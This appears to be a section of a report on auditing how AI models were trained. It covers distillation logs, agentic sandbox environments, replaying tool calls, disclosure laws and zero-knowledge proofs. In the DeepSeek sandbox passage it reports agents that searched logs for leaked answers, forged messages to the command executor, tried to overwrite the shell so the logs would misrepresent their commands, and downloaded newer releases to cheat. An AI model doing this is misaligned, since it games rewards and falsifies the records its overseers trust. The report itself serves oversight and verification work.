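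A developer that trains this way should declare every teacher, its weight in the loss, and which samples it graded. If one of the tutor's ten teachers were a coding agent, the student model's early algebra might look the same.

### Storing the grades

The obvious way to record this signal is to store all the probabilities, but they take up an enormous amount of space. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per value, the 15.75 billion tokens in Fanucci and El Hassani's run would need

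$$15.75 \times 10^9 \times 100{,}000 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 3.15 \text{ petabytes}$$

compared with 63 gigabytes for the tokens themselves, or 50,000 times as much. If several teachers graded the same text, each would add another 3.15 petabytes. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, give a similar estimate of 128 petabytes for a trillion tokens with the vocabulary of Llama 3, which works out at about one byte per value.

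DeepSeek temporarily keeps the teacher's last hidden state, a list of numbers, instead of the scores for every token in the vocabulary. When the student trains, the system passes this list through the teacher's output layer to recover those scores.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, give the sizes for an 8-billion-parameter teacher with a vocabulary of about 152,000. Applied to the same 15.75 billion tokens, they come to:

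| What the log keeps | Bytes per token | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The token | 4 | 63 GB |
| The 256 highest probabilities | 1,536 | 24 TB |
| The last hidden state | 8,192 | 129 TB |
| A value for every possible token | 303,872 | 4.8 PB |

The second row records everything the teacher gave the student if the student trained on only the top 256 probabilities, but not if it trained on the full vocabulary. Khanbayov and Kurban show that an auditor who knows the teacher's output layer would need at least 4,097 probabilities per position to work out the rest. The hidden state is also sufficient and takes less space. In their test, the loss calculated from stored hidden states equalled the loss from the live teacher at all 200 training steps.

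Anshumann and colleagues suggest keeping a much smaller record by sampling tokens at random from the teacher's distribution. With only 12 different tokens per position, the resulting update pointed within 4 degrees of the update from the full distribution, compared with 30 degrees when keeping the 300 highest probabilities. Such a sample would give an auditor a fair picture of the teacher's probabilities on average, but it would usually miss rare tokens at any particular position.

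A better solution is to keep the teacher's weights instead of its output probabilities. An auditor can recompute all 3.15 petabytes of probabilities from the 63 gigabytes of text and the weights of a 9-billion-parameter teacher, which take up 18 gigabytes. Ten teachers the size of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, with 1.6 trillion parameters each, would take up 16 terabytes at one byte per parameter. DeepSeek already holds its teachers' weights in central storage during training, so it would mainly have to avoid deleting them.

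Stored hidden states are also weaker evidence. An auditor who has only the output layer can turn the states into probabilities but can't tell whether the declared teacher produced them. The auditor can check this with the full weights by running the teacher over the log. For instance, the auditor could take 300 of the tutor's algebra solutions and look for places where the teacher favoured a shell command. Rounding differences don't matter here, though they could for an exact replay of the weight updates.

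### Teachers on another company's server

If the developer can use its teacher model only through another company's interface, it cannot save the weights, and the provider may change or retire the model before the audit starts. If the interface offers no control over the seed, nobody outside the provider can reproduce an answer exactly.

The teacher's history may be just as hard to get. According to Nief and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues reliably found subliminal learning when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's interface. To study why it happens, Nief and colleagues used models with public weights instead, because OpenAI doesn't give details of its fine-tuning procedure. An auditor of the tutor would face the same obstacle.

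The developer can at least store every request and response in full, with the date, settings and exact model name. If the teacher also supplied probabilities, the developer should store those too, because it may be impossible to compute them again. The auditor can search and read the stored text and, while the teacher is still available, test whether it still writes in the same way. The developer could still have invented some of the responses, or requested a hundred for each one it kept.

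Signed receipts would help with both problems. For each request, the provider would use a secret key to sign a hash of the request, the response, the settings, the model version and the time. Anyone with the matching public key could check the signature, and the developer couldn't forge it. If the provider also numbered each customer's receipts, the auditor could detect missing responses from gaps in the numbering.

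A receipt wouldn't show how the provider had trained the model, or whether a version name always referred to the same weights. The provider could add a hash of the weights to each receipt, keep retired versions for a fixed period, and rerun a sample of requests for the auditor. The auditor would still have to trust the provider, but the provider may have less reason to lie than the developer does.

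Stored responses also allow an experiment that doesn't need the teacher. The auditor takes the checkpoint from which the tutor's fine-tuning began, trains one copy on the stored answers using the declared settings, and trains another on a trusted model's answers to the same prompts. The auditor then compares how the two copies behave when given tools. Dubiński and colleagues made a similar comparison in their letter-counting experiment. A control student trained on the base model's answers to the same 11,000 prompts got no better at counting, so the other student's improvement must have come from its teacher.

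The auditor would need to train several copies of each kind, because results can vary widely between runs. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, three students were trained in the same way, each on records from a separate run of the teacher. They chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of single-turn tests. The comparison could also fail to reveal a habit that appears only after a trigger. For example, an auditor who never included a female name in a prompt would have missed the French.

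## Environments that answer back

A token check skips everything in a rollout that the policy didn't write. For the mathematics tutor, the skipped text is only the question. In an agentic rollout, it can be most of the text, including file listings, error messages, test results and web pages. The policy's next words depend on these replies from the environment, so an auditor who wants to regenerate the rollout has to regenerate the replies as well.

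### What an environment package contains

Harbor, a framework for running agents on tasks, keeps each task in its own folder. According to Harbor's *Task Structure*, the folder holds a written instruction, a definition of the container (an isolated set of files and programs) in which the agent works, a test script that writes the reward to a file, a settings file and sometimes a worked solution. With invented values, part of the settings file might be:

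```toml
[agent]
timeout_sec = 1800

[environment]
docker_image = "example/algebra-shell:v3"
allow_internet = true

[[environment.mcp_servers]]
name = "file-editor"
```

The image is the starting state, a saved copy of every file in the container before the agent does anything. The last two lines connect the agent to a server that provides tools. Harbor's example has time limits but no turn limit, so the auditor would have to look for a turn limit in the training program's settings. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes training on such folders. The software starts a fresh container for each rollout, gives the policy the instruction, runs the policy's tool calls inside the container, and runs the test script once at the end.

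One folder per task is more than a set of algebra questions needs. NVIDIA's *Prepare Tasks*, part of the documentation for an environment library called NeMo Gym, recommends a simpler format when many tasks share the same tools and scoring. The dataset is a text file with one row per task, and a separate program, the resources server, contains the tools and the scoring code. In the format that NVIDIA's *Data* sets out, a shortened row for the tutor would be:

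```json
{
  "responses_create_params": {"input": "What is 15 * 7?", "tools": []},
  "expected_answer": "105",
  "agent_ref": {"name": "math_with_judge_simple_agent"}
}
```

The question and answer come from an example in NVIDIA's *Prepare and Validate*. The row contains the policy's input and the data the scorer uses, but no transcript. Transcripts are generated only during training, when the software sends the question to the policy.

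The `agent_ref` field in each row determines which agent program handles the task, and therefore which resources server is used. A single file can mix tasks for several servers, and the auditor can count the rows for each server and then read its code. A preparation tool adds the field automatically, so the auditor needs the prepared file rather than the one the developer wrote by hand. NVIDIA also lets developers apply a prompt template at rollout time and repeat a dataset by changing a setting, so a row may not contain the full prompt, and the number of rows may not reflect how often the policy saw each task.

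### Which contents point to agentic training

Some parts of a package make sense only if the policy acts over several steps, while others would also appear in an honest tutor's package.

| What the auditor finds | Does it point to agentic training? |
|---|---|
| A code repository as the starting state, with tests that check the edited files | Yes, because the policy has to change files to score |
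| A shell, browser or file editor whose output goes back to the policy | Yes, if the policy gets more than one turn |
| A container that keeps its files from one call to the next | Usually |
| A program that runs code | Unclear, because the scorer may use it once to grade an answer |
| A simulated user | Unclear, because a tutoring conversation needs one too |
| Internet access | Unclear, because the test script may only be downloading its own software |

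The code runner is probably the hardest of these to judge. Suppose the tutor's policy answers some questions with a short Python program, and the scorer runs the program once to check whether it prints the right number. The output never enters the policy's context, so this is ordinary single-turn training. If the software adds the output to the context and lets the policy try again, the same code runner becomes a tool. The package may look identical in both cases, but when the runner only grades, the rollout contains no text from it between the policy's first token and its last.

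The type of container is weak evidence of whether a tutor is an agent. DeepSeek's sandbox system, DSec, has a separate service for short jobs that leave nothing behind, such as compiling a program or judging a programming contest entry. Its ordinary containers keep edited files, installed packages and running services between calls. A tutor that used only the short-job service would look less like an agent, but it could still be one, because the training program could return each output to the policy and resend the files with the next call.

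A high turn limit does not show how long the rollouts were. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts at one household task by the same checkpoint. One succeeded after 14 turns, and the other failed after reaching the 50-turn limit.

### Seeding the world and seeding the policy

Many environments are partly random. A simulated customer may have a random complaint, and a game may start from a random map. The seed for these choices, called the world seed, is separate from the seed used to sample the policy's tokens, and the auditor needs both.

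Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues (2026), in *TANDEM*, keep the two apart. They trained teams of small simulated agents on tasks such as firefighting, using 1,000 episodes of 12 parallel worlds each. For episode $e$ and world $j$, counting the worlds from 0, the world seed was

$$301 + (e-1) \times 12 + j$$

The fourth world of episode 5 therefore had seed $301 + 48 + 3 = 352$. The world seed set the layout, where the fires started and the noise in the agents' observations. A second seed, 42 in every run, controlled the starting weights, the agents' choice of actions and the order of the training data. The researchers wanted every training method to face the same 12,000 worlds, so the world seed depended only on the episode and world numbers. They kept seeds 201 to 300 for the final test, which makes it easy to confirm that no test world appeared in training.

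An auditor with this formula can rebuild all the starting worlds without the policy. Later events also depend on the policy, because a fire the agents put out doesn't spread. Rebuilding those events also requires random draws that don't shift when an agent takes an extra action, so the environment should use a counter-based generator.

The formula is as predictable as INTELLECT-2's rule for choosing questions, so an audited run should compute the world seeds from the step's seed $s_t$, which the developer can't choose. In a group of 16 attempts at the same task, every attempt should start in the same world. Otherwise, the scores would partly reflect which attempts got easier worlds. The world seed would therefore depend on $s_t$ and the group number, but not on the rollout number.

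### What breaks regeneration

Seeds control only the randomness inside the package. Much of what an agent works with lies outside it.

**Live websites and services** change, go offline or limit the number of requests. The tests in *DynSTEER* (2026) use 509 tool-use scenarios that run entirely on local software, partly to avoid downtime and changing reply formats.

**Package indexes**, from which programmers download software libraries, constantly add new versions, so a command that installs the latest version of a library may install something different next month. This can affect the score as well as the rollout. Harbor's test scripts install their own software when they run, and its example installs a testing program without specifying a version.

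**Clocks** can affect results wherever there is a time limit. Huang and colleagues measured a chess program while other jobs used half the machine's capacity. Each step took 45.2% longer than on a quiet machine, or 17.3% longer with DeepSeek's scheduling controls. A move that takes 0.9 seconds on the quiet machine would therefore miss a one-second limit on the busy one, with or without those controls. To reproduce a game lost this way, the auditor would have to know how busy the machine was.

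**Concurrent processes** can finish in a different order each time. If two programs write to the same file, the order of their lines may change, and a web server may not be ready when the next command contacts it. Neighbouring rollouts can also interfere with each other. In one case at DeepSeek, an agent searching every file on its system reached a special file that triggered a bug and crashed the operating system's kernel. Containers share a kernel, so a crash like this can end unrelated rollouts.

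**Models inside the environment** may simulate the user or a tool, or judge the answers. Each is another generator, so the auditor can treat it like a teacher model, for example by running a token check on the simulated user's messages.

A judge needs particular care because a tiny numerical difference can turn its verdict from a 0 into a 1. In the earlier group of 16 answers, the 4 right ones each got a value of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. If the judge changes its verdict on one wrong answer, 5 count as right and the values become about +1.48 and −0.67, which alters the weight update for all 16 answers. The auditor should therefore replay the update with the logged verdicts, then check separately how often the declared judge agrees with them.

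Agents vary between runs even when their tools don't need the internet. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) tested agents on invented financial tasks with simulated tools. Claude Sonnet 4, running on its provider's servers, handled each of 50 data problems three times. It reached the same decision all three times on 42 problems but called the same tools in the same order on only 13. When given a trade with a negative price, it decided to quarantine the record in every run, but only in the first did it also call the tool for alerting a human. An auditor who compared only the final decisions would have missed this difference.

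### DeepSeek's sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated container or virtual machine in which a policy can run commands without damaging anything outside it. One unit of DSec, DeepSeek's sandbox system, has about 160 machines and serves about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, with up to 380,000 open at once. That is an average of about 35 new sandboxes per second, close to the rate at which Beam's system produced rollouts, though DeepSeek also uses its sandboxes to test finished models. In a one-week sample, half of the containers lasted longer than 17.4 minutes, and 1 in 100 lasted more than three hours.

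*DeepSeek-V4* describes a log for each sandbox that records every command and its result in order. With this log, DeepSeek can trace each change in a sandbox to the command that caused it, reproduce past sessions, and resume interrupted rollouts. When the scheduler took the GPUs away from a training job, the sandbox survived but the program that ran the rollout did not. After the restart, DSec went through the log and returned the stored result of each finished command instead of running the command again. This was faster and prevented errors, such as adding the same line to a file twice.

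Huang and colleagues explain that from DeepSeek-V4.1 onwards, the program running the rollout also runs on DSec, outside the GPU cluster. When a job loses its GPUs, DSec pauses the sandboxes and frees most of their memory. When the GPUs return, the job reconnects and the rollout continues from its live state instead of being reconstructed from the command log.

This is sensible engineering, but it means auditors can count less on the log being kept. DeepSeek used to need a complete list of commands and results to keep its training running. Now it needs the live state, which shows the files at one moment but not the steps that led there, and DSec has to keep that state only until the rollout ends. The log would still be useful for tracing changes and reproducing old sessions, but a developer can give up those uses without interrupting its training, so an audit rule should explicitly require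 the log.

DeepSeek's experience also shows that the policy itself can threaten the record. Agents searched the sandbox software's logs for leaked answers and sent forged messages to the program that executes commands. Some tried to overwrite the shell, the program that interprets commands, so that later commands would do something else. If this worked, the log would show a harmless command while the machine did something different. DeepSeek responded by restricting access to its logs and communication channels. An auditor should also ask for a copy of the log kept outside the sandbox, where the policy can't reach it.

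### One tool call, replayed and re-executed

Suppose an auditor is looking at the seventh tool call in a rollout. The policy ran a set of tests, and the log contains:

```text
command:  pytest -q
reply:    1 failed, 4 passed in 0.31s
```

The policy then opened the file with the failing function.

With log replay, the auditor first hashes the record and compares it with the developer's commitment. A match shows that nobody has changed the reply since the developer committed to it. The auditor then runs a token check with the declared checkpoint, using the logged reply as part of the context. If the tokens before and after the reply match, the checkpoint would plausibly have written this command at this point and opened that file after reading the result. The auditor never runs the tests, so both checks would still pass if the developer had made up the reply and shown it to the policy.

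To re-execute the call, the auditor starts a container from the declared image and runs the first six commands, because they edited the files that the tests check. The auditor then runs the seventh and gets, say, "1 failed, 4 passed in 0.29s". The duration will nearly always differ from the logged one, so both sides have to agree beforehand to ignore it. Khatchadourian warns against ignoring fields merely to raise the agreement rate. A different account number in a tool call usually matters. If all five tests pass instead, either the log is false, the image is wrong, or one of the tests gives varying results. Running the seventh command ten more times would help to tell which.

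| Question | Log replay | Re-execution |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the reply since the commitment? | Answers it | Not needed |
| Would the checkpoint have written these commands, given these replies? | Answers it, with a token check | Doesn't answer it |
| Would the declared environment give this reply? | Doesn't answer it | Answers it, if nothing outside the package has changed |
| Did the policy's work earn the logged reward? | Only if the scorer reads nothing but the text | Answers it, by running the tests on the rebuilt files |

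Log replay is usually enough to determine whether the tutor's developer trained an agent. A policy that learned from 40 turns of shell commands learned to act over many steps, even if somebody made up the shell's replies. Re-execution matters more when the developer claims that a tool was harmless. If the declaration lists a calculator but the log contains a reply that no calculator would give, the policy was using something else.

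Re-execution takes little compute compared with regenerating the policy's text, because it doesn't need the model. Huang and colleagues replaced the model with a prerecorded list of tool calls when they compared two ways of loading files into sandboxes. They also found that about 90% of sandboxes used no more than 5% of their requested processor time, since a sandbox spends much of its time waiting for the model's next command. A single DeepSeek machine has run 3,200 containers at once, so 300 sampled rollouts would easily fit on one.

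The word "replay" covers both procedures, and sometimes others, so a declaration has to define it. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), which turns stored telemetry into tasks for agents, distinguishes three kinds: rerunning the task selection, recomputing the correct answers from the source data, and rerunning the scorer on stored transcripts. The system in *R-LAM* (2026) reuses logged actions without rerunning them and assumes that its external tools always return the same output for the same input. That assumption is reasonable for continuing an experiment, but reusing logged actions can't test it.

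The recorder can also fail. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that by default notes its own errors and lets the agent continue. Most users would want this, but in an audit it could leave gaps that look like inactivity, so the recorder should stop the rollout instead. Khatchadourian's software had a worse problem, because it rewrote the logs of cases where the decision had varied between runs and put empty lists in place of the tools' outputs. An auditor replaying those logs would think the tools had returned nothing.

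### Frozen images and recorded replies

Re-execution works only if the auditor can start from the same files. The settings file above identifies its image by a tag, `v3`, and anyone who controls the image store can later attach that tag to a different image. The declaration should give the image's hash, and the developer should keep the image. For one of its tests, *DynSTEER* sampled 100 software tasks but could use only the 39 whose images loaded.

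Saving the instructions for building an environment, instead of its disk image, may not work either. At DeepSeek, AI agents build environments by setting up a sandbox and then saving a snapshot of its disk. The snapshot is generated data, and rebuilding it would mean repeating the agent's whole session.

The sandbox images DeepSeek used in a single week came to about 134 terabytes, over three times the size of the token log for the large run described earlier, though they would fit on seven 20-terabyte drives. DeepSeek saves space by storing the operating system, the task's files and the shared tools as separate layers and combining them when a sandbox starts, so the declaration needs a hash for each layer. An auditor who re-executes 300 rollouts may need nearly 300 different images, since most images serve only a few sandboxes in any one job. At the 4 to 12 gigabytes that Huang and colleagues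 give for typical images, that is 1.2 to 3.6 terabytes. The rollouts would read only a small part of this, because sandboxes in the sample used 4 to 13% of the data in their images.

The network is harder to freeze. The developer can route all traffic through a proxy, a program that forwards each request and saves the reply. During re-execution, the proxy returns the saved replies and nothing reaches the internet. This works well when the auditor repeats the logged commands, because most requests will be the same. Some will still differ, for example if they contain the current time or a random identifier, so the proxy needs rules for matching them to the saved ones.

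Replay works much less well if the auditor runs the policy again. One changed token could lead the policy to search for something else, and the proxy would have no saved reply. Khatchadourian points out that a fixed list of replies is therefore not enough, and that the experimenter needs a rule for calls that match no saved reply. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system stops the replay at any divergence. For an audit, that is safer than fetching a live page, which would mix old evidence with new.

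Recorded replies can also take up a lot of space. If each of 100 million rollouts loaded 20 web pages of 2 megabytes each, the replies would total 4 petabytes. Storing identical replies only once would reduce this, perhaps by a lot, because many rollouts install the same libraries. The developer could also keep only the text that the policy received, which the token log already contains. That is enough for log replay but not for re-execution, because a program in the sandbox may have used parts of a page that the policy never received.

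The easiest solution is to limit what the policy can connect to. DeepSeek sets network rules for each sandbox and can allow one package index while blocking another. It does this mainly to stop agents from looking up answers, which they had done by downloading newer releases of the software they were supposed to write. A copy of the package index frozen on a fixed date would prevent some of that cheating and let an auditor install the same versions a year later. The network rules can change between stages of a task, so the log has to record which rules applied when each command ran.

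## Disclosure, inspection and confidentiality

Most of the checks described so far need something that only the developer has, such as the log, the generator's code or old checkpoints. Developers have commercial reasons to keep these to themselves, and current law mostly requires them only to publish a description. How much an auditor can establish about the mathematics tutor depends on which of three levels of access they have:

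- **A published statement.** The developer describes its training data in public. The auditor can look for contradictions with other public facts but has no records to check the description against.
- **Inspection of logs and code.** The auditor reads the records and could find a turn limit of 50 or a rollout full of shell commands. The records could still be false.
- **Verification by re-running.** The auditor runs token checks, regenerates samples or replays weight updates, which exposes many false records.

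### Europe's public summary

Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market must publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the required form. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and developers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, so in principle it covers reinforcement learning.

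The section on synthetic data covers training "directly on the outputs of another AI model". The developer ticks yes or no to say whether it did this, gives the type of data (text, images and so on), and names the models that generated it. If a model isn't on the market, the developer describes it instead. The tutor's developer would have to name the teacher model, but not give the prompts, the seeds or the number of solutions. It could also leave out most of its filtering, because the section excludes the use of AI to clean data.

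The words "another AI model" fit reinforcement learning badly, because the policy writes its own training text. The section's mention of AI feedback in reinforcement learning would cover a model that judges answers, but a program scores the tutor's answers. The tutor's rollouts probably belong under "other sources of data", where the developer describes in its own words anything the other sections don't cover. That section's examples include data that humans generate through reinforcement learning, but not rollouts or environments. A developer could write that its model practised school mathematics without mentioning that it used a shell.

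The figures for size are just as coarse. For text, the developer picks one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The developer is allowed to leave "dynamic datasets" out of the estimate, and that term might cover rollouts. Counting rollouts would often not change the range. For example, adding the 15.75 billion tokens from Fanucci and El Hassani's agentic run to Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining would keep the total in the top range.

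The duty also applies only to general-purpose models, so the tutor's developer could argue that the tutor is exempt because it is a narrow tool. Whether the tutor is narrow is what the auditor wants to test.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission says the office will supervise the summaries without checking whether a developer used specific content in training. A European summary is therefore still only the developer's published statement, although the developer now risks a fine if it is false.

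The Commission's powers go beyond the summary. It can evaluate models and restrict their market access, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers who sign the voluntary Code of Practice also agree to give the AI Office their model documentation on request, according to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the topics on the documentation form, which include the training process, the data and the computing used. Signatories keep old versions of the form for ten years after a model's release. These measures come closer to inspection, but the form contains much less than a log, the ten-year rule doesn't cover rollouts, and evaluating a finished model isn't the same as re-running its training.

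Early enforcement has partly aimed to get developers to publish anything at all. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that officials asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and contacted developers who hadn't published the training-data form. Many had given only cursory information, or none. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may be more useful than the form for finding an undeclared training run.

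### California and China

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets since 1 January 2026. The summary must address twelve topics, including whether the system "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation in its development". Developers may also explain what the synthetic data was for, but this is optional.

FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* defines synthetic data generation as a process that uses "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. Seed data here means example data, not a random-number seed. The definition fits a teacher that writes new algebra problems in the style of old ones. It fits the policy's rollouts less well, since an answer doesn't imitate the question, and a shell session is even less like an imitation. The item on synthetic data doesn't require developers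 to disclose the generator or the environments, and a developer can satisfy it with one sentence.

The AI company xAI sued to stop the law in December 2025. In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to prove the law unconstitutional, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, said in July that it expected an opinion later in the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

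China's standards involve reading the data, but the purpose is to find unlawful and harmful content. TC260-003, a 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, directs providers of generative AI to check at least 4,000 random items of training data by hand, of which at least 96% must pass. The provider can do this review itself. Related national standards, including GB/T 45652-2025 on training data, took effect in November 2025. If 1% of the tutor's data were shell sessions, a sample of 4,000 would contain about 40 of them, but the reviewers would have no reason to object to them. This kind of sampling is also possible only if the developer has kept the data.

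### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic both posted documents to comply with the California law. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's as a short summary and Anthropic's as more structured, and expects other developers to base theirs on these two.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers synthetic data in one sentence: "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." It also mentions public data, data from partners, and information that users and human trainers provide, and gives the total size as trillions of tokens. It names no dataset or teacher model and doesn't mention reinforcement learning, environments or tools.

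Anthropic's document lists four types of data: text, images, human preference data, and safety and adversarial data. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, quotes its line about "internal generation", which continues throughout development. Johnston objects that the document is too vague to comply with the law and that "billions of tokens" is a large underestimate. The second objection seems fair, given the size of Beam's pretraining data. Johnston still thinks Anthropic's disclosure may be the best among its peers.

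If the tutor's developer copied OpenAI's sentence about synthetic data, the sentence would be true whether the developer had trained the model only on algebra or had spent a month training it to repair software.

### The developer's objections

In its lawsuit, xAI called the Californian law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that its datasets are valuable because nobody else knows what is in them. The Commission accepted part of this argument when it wrote the European template, which protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models", and for generated data this protection largely covers the description of the generator.

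The objection is stronger for a generator than for a list of websites. The code and prompts behind billions of tokens may fit in a few megabytes, and a competitor who had them could skip the experiments used to develop them and make similar data. Publishing an environment would also let other developers train on its tasks and answer keys, which would make it useless as a test.

But this is mainly an argument against publication. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page about a brief supporting the Californian law, argues that the public needs to know more about systems that are becoming part of online life. An auditor can find out whether the tutor's policy had a shell without making its prompts public. The developer may still worry that the auditor's staff could later work for a competitor, or that the auditor may represent a rival government.

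Logs can also contain personal data. If the developer used real pupils' questions as prompts, the log may include their names or details about their schools, and a policy that browses the web may load pages about private individuals. The developer can't just delete the names before an audit, because that would change the record's hash and the token check would run on different text from what the policy received. It is better to replace the names before the policy receives the prompt, so that the log and the training data agree.

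To protect any confidential details left in a record, the developer can hash each field separately and then combine the hashes. To withhold a pupil's name, it gives the auditor the hash of that field and the full text of the others, and the auditor can still check the record against the commitment. The developer needs to add a secret random number to short fields before hashing them, because otherwise somebody could hash a list of common names and look for a match. However, the auditor can't run a full token check on a rollout whose prompt is partly hidden.

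### Opening records only on challenge

A developer can commit to its whole log and open only the records that the auditor picks. If the auditor picks 300 rollouts from 100 million, the developer reveals 0.0003% of them. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, applies a similar principle in a design for pretraining, where a developer can prove that a batch belongs to a committed dataset without revealing the rest.

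This protects most of the data well but does little to protect the generator. If all the tutor's rollouts use the same system prompt, the auditor learns it from the first one it reads. The auditor also needs the environment's image to re-execute a tool call and a checkpoint to regenerate a rollout. A developer may be willing to disclose all of this only if it can control where the auditor works.

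### A cluster that both sides trust

Suppose the developer and the auditor buy a few machines from a supplier that neither controls, inspect them together, and install them in a room without a network connection. The developer brings its log, code and checkpoints on encrypted drives. The auditor brings its checking programs, which the developer reads first to make sure they don't copy out secrets. Both sides look at the results after the programs run, but only the results they agreed beforehand to release leave the room. Afterwards, they wipe or destroy the drives.

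The cluster can be small. One machine with eight GPUs of the type the developer used could regenerate 300 rollouts from a run like Beam's in a little over two hours, and scan a 40-terabyte log overnight. Replaying a long series of weight updates would take a larger cluster or more time.

Both sides have to trust the hardware, and each may suspect the other of tampering with it. Chips with a trusted execution environment offer a way to establish that trust without a shared room. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes these environments as isolated modules that can hide both a program and its input, and produce a certificate that a particular program gave a particular output. The certificate doesn't show that the input was true, so a forged log would get one as easily as a genuine log.

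Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a few companies make such hardware, which is a serious weakness if rival governments have to rely on it. They estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install. A sealed room doesn't need new chips, but the two sides have to agree on a supplier, and the developer has to let its most valuable files leave the building.

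The results can leak secrets too. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so 300 of them carry at most 300 bits, or about 38 characters of plain text. A ten-page report could contain the developer's entire system prompt. The two sides should therefore agree on the form and number of the answers as well as on the programs.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can keep its files and still show that it did a calculation correctly. Suppose it knows a secret number $x$ for which $x^3 + x = 30$. It splits the calculation into steps:

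$$a = x \cdot x, \qquad b = a \cdot x, \qquad b + x = 30$$

It can then prove that it has numbers satisfying all three equations without revealing that $x$ is 3. This example is easy to solve, but nobody can work out a model's weights from their hash. The tutor's developer could prove, for instance, that it has weights matching the hash in its declaration, and that those weights would have picked the logged tokens given the committed seed.

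Checking such a proof usually takes far less work than repeating the calculation. Producing it takes far more, because a single pass through a large language model involves billions of multiplications for every token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues summarise what researchers had demonstrated by mid-2026:

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | Running a model once | 81 million parameters | About an hour |
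| zkLLM | One pass through a language model | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds |

A fourth system, zkDL, proved full training steps, but only for image-type networks with tens of millions of parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports 17 to 31 seconds for each LoRA step on texts of 2,048 tokens. Its final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, and an auditor can check it in under 0.2 seconds. These results are useful for a narrow tool, but the proofs cover only the LoRA add-on, not how the developer made the rest of the model.

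At zkLLM's speed, proving 300 sampled rollouts would take up to 75 hours, if each rollout fits in one pass and the policy has at most 13 billion parameters. Proving 100 million rollouts would take about a million machine-days, so sampling is as necessary for proofs as it is for regeneration.

These systems also use exact whole-number arithmetic, while GPUs round floating-point numbers, so developers have to convert the model first. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the proof-friendly version had 2 to 3% higher perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error. The proof covers the converted calculation, not the one the GPU would normally do. If the developer trained on ordinary GPUs, a small change could go unnoticed because the two calculations already differ slightly.

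### The dispute over frontier training

Shavit wrote in 2023 that zero-knowledge methods couldn't efficiently handle long training runs on models with billions of parameters. Baker and colleagues later cited an estimate that they would make training about 500,000 times as expensive, and warned that the developer would also have to reveal the model's architecture. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued that both problems come from the way people had built such proofs. They propose a design for pretraining that works as follows:

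1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its training procedure, dataset and starting weights.
2. At every step, the GPUs hash selected intermediate results from each layer, while network taps hash the traffic between machines.
3. The auditor picks a step and a random set of numbers from it.
4. The developer repeats the step on its own GPUs and feeds the results into a proving program. The program checks them against the published hashes and recalculates only the numbers that the auditor picked.

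The saving comes from the last step, because the program doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation. It also checks the GPU's real floating-point arithmetic. For a model with 405 billion parameters and a training budget of $100 million, the researchers estimate that the developer would pay an extra $2 million to $10 million. They think a working demonstration is possible within about three years.

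These figures are estimates, and some depend on software that doesn't exist yet. The largest overhead comes from making the arithmetic deterministic, which added 1.6 to 8.2% in a test on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs. When developers split individual layers across GPUs, the existing deterministic settings reduce communication speed by 64 to 89%. The researchers propose a new program to avoid this slowdown, and their total doesn't include it.

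Sampling also limits what a proof can detect. An auditor who checks 4,605 random entries in a matrix is almost certain to notice if at least 1% are wrong. If only 0.01% are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is $0.9999^{4605}$, or about 63%.

The researchers list thirteen unsolved problems. They say their riskiest milestone is the proof of backpropagation, the calculation behind weight updates, and that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a million parameters or more. That is hard to reconcile with their descriptions of VeriLoRA and zkDL, unless they mean a proof that uses real floating-point arithmetic.

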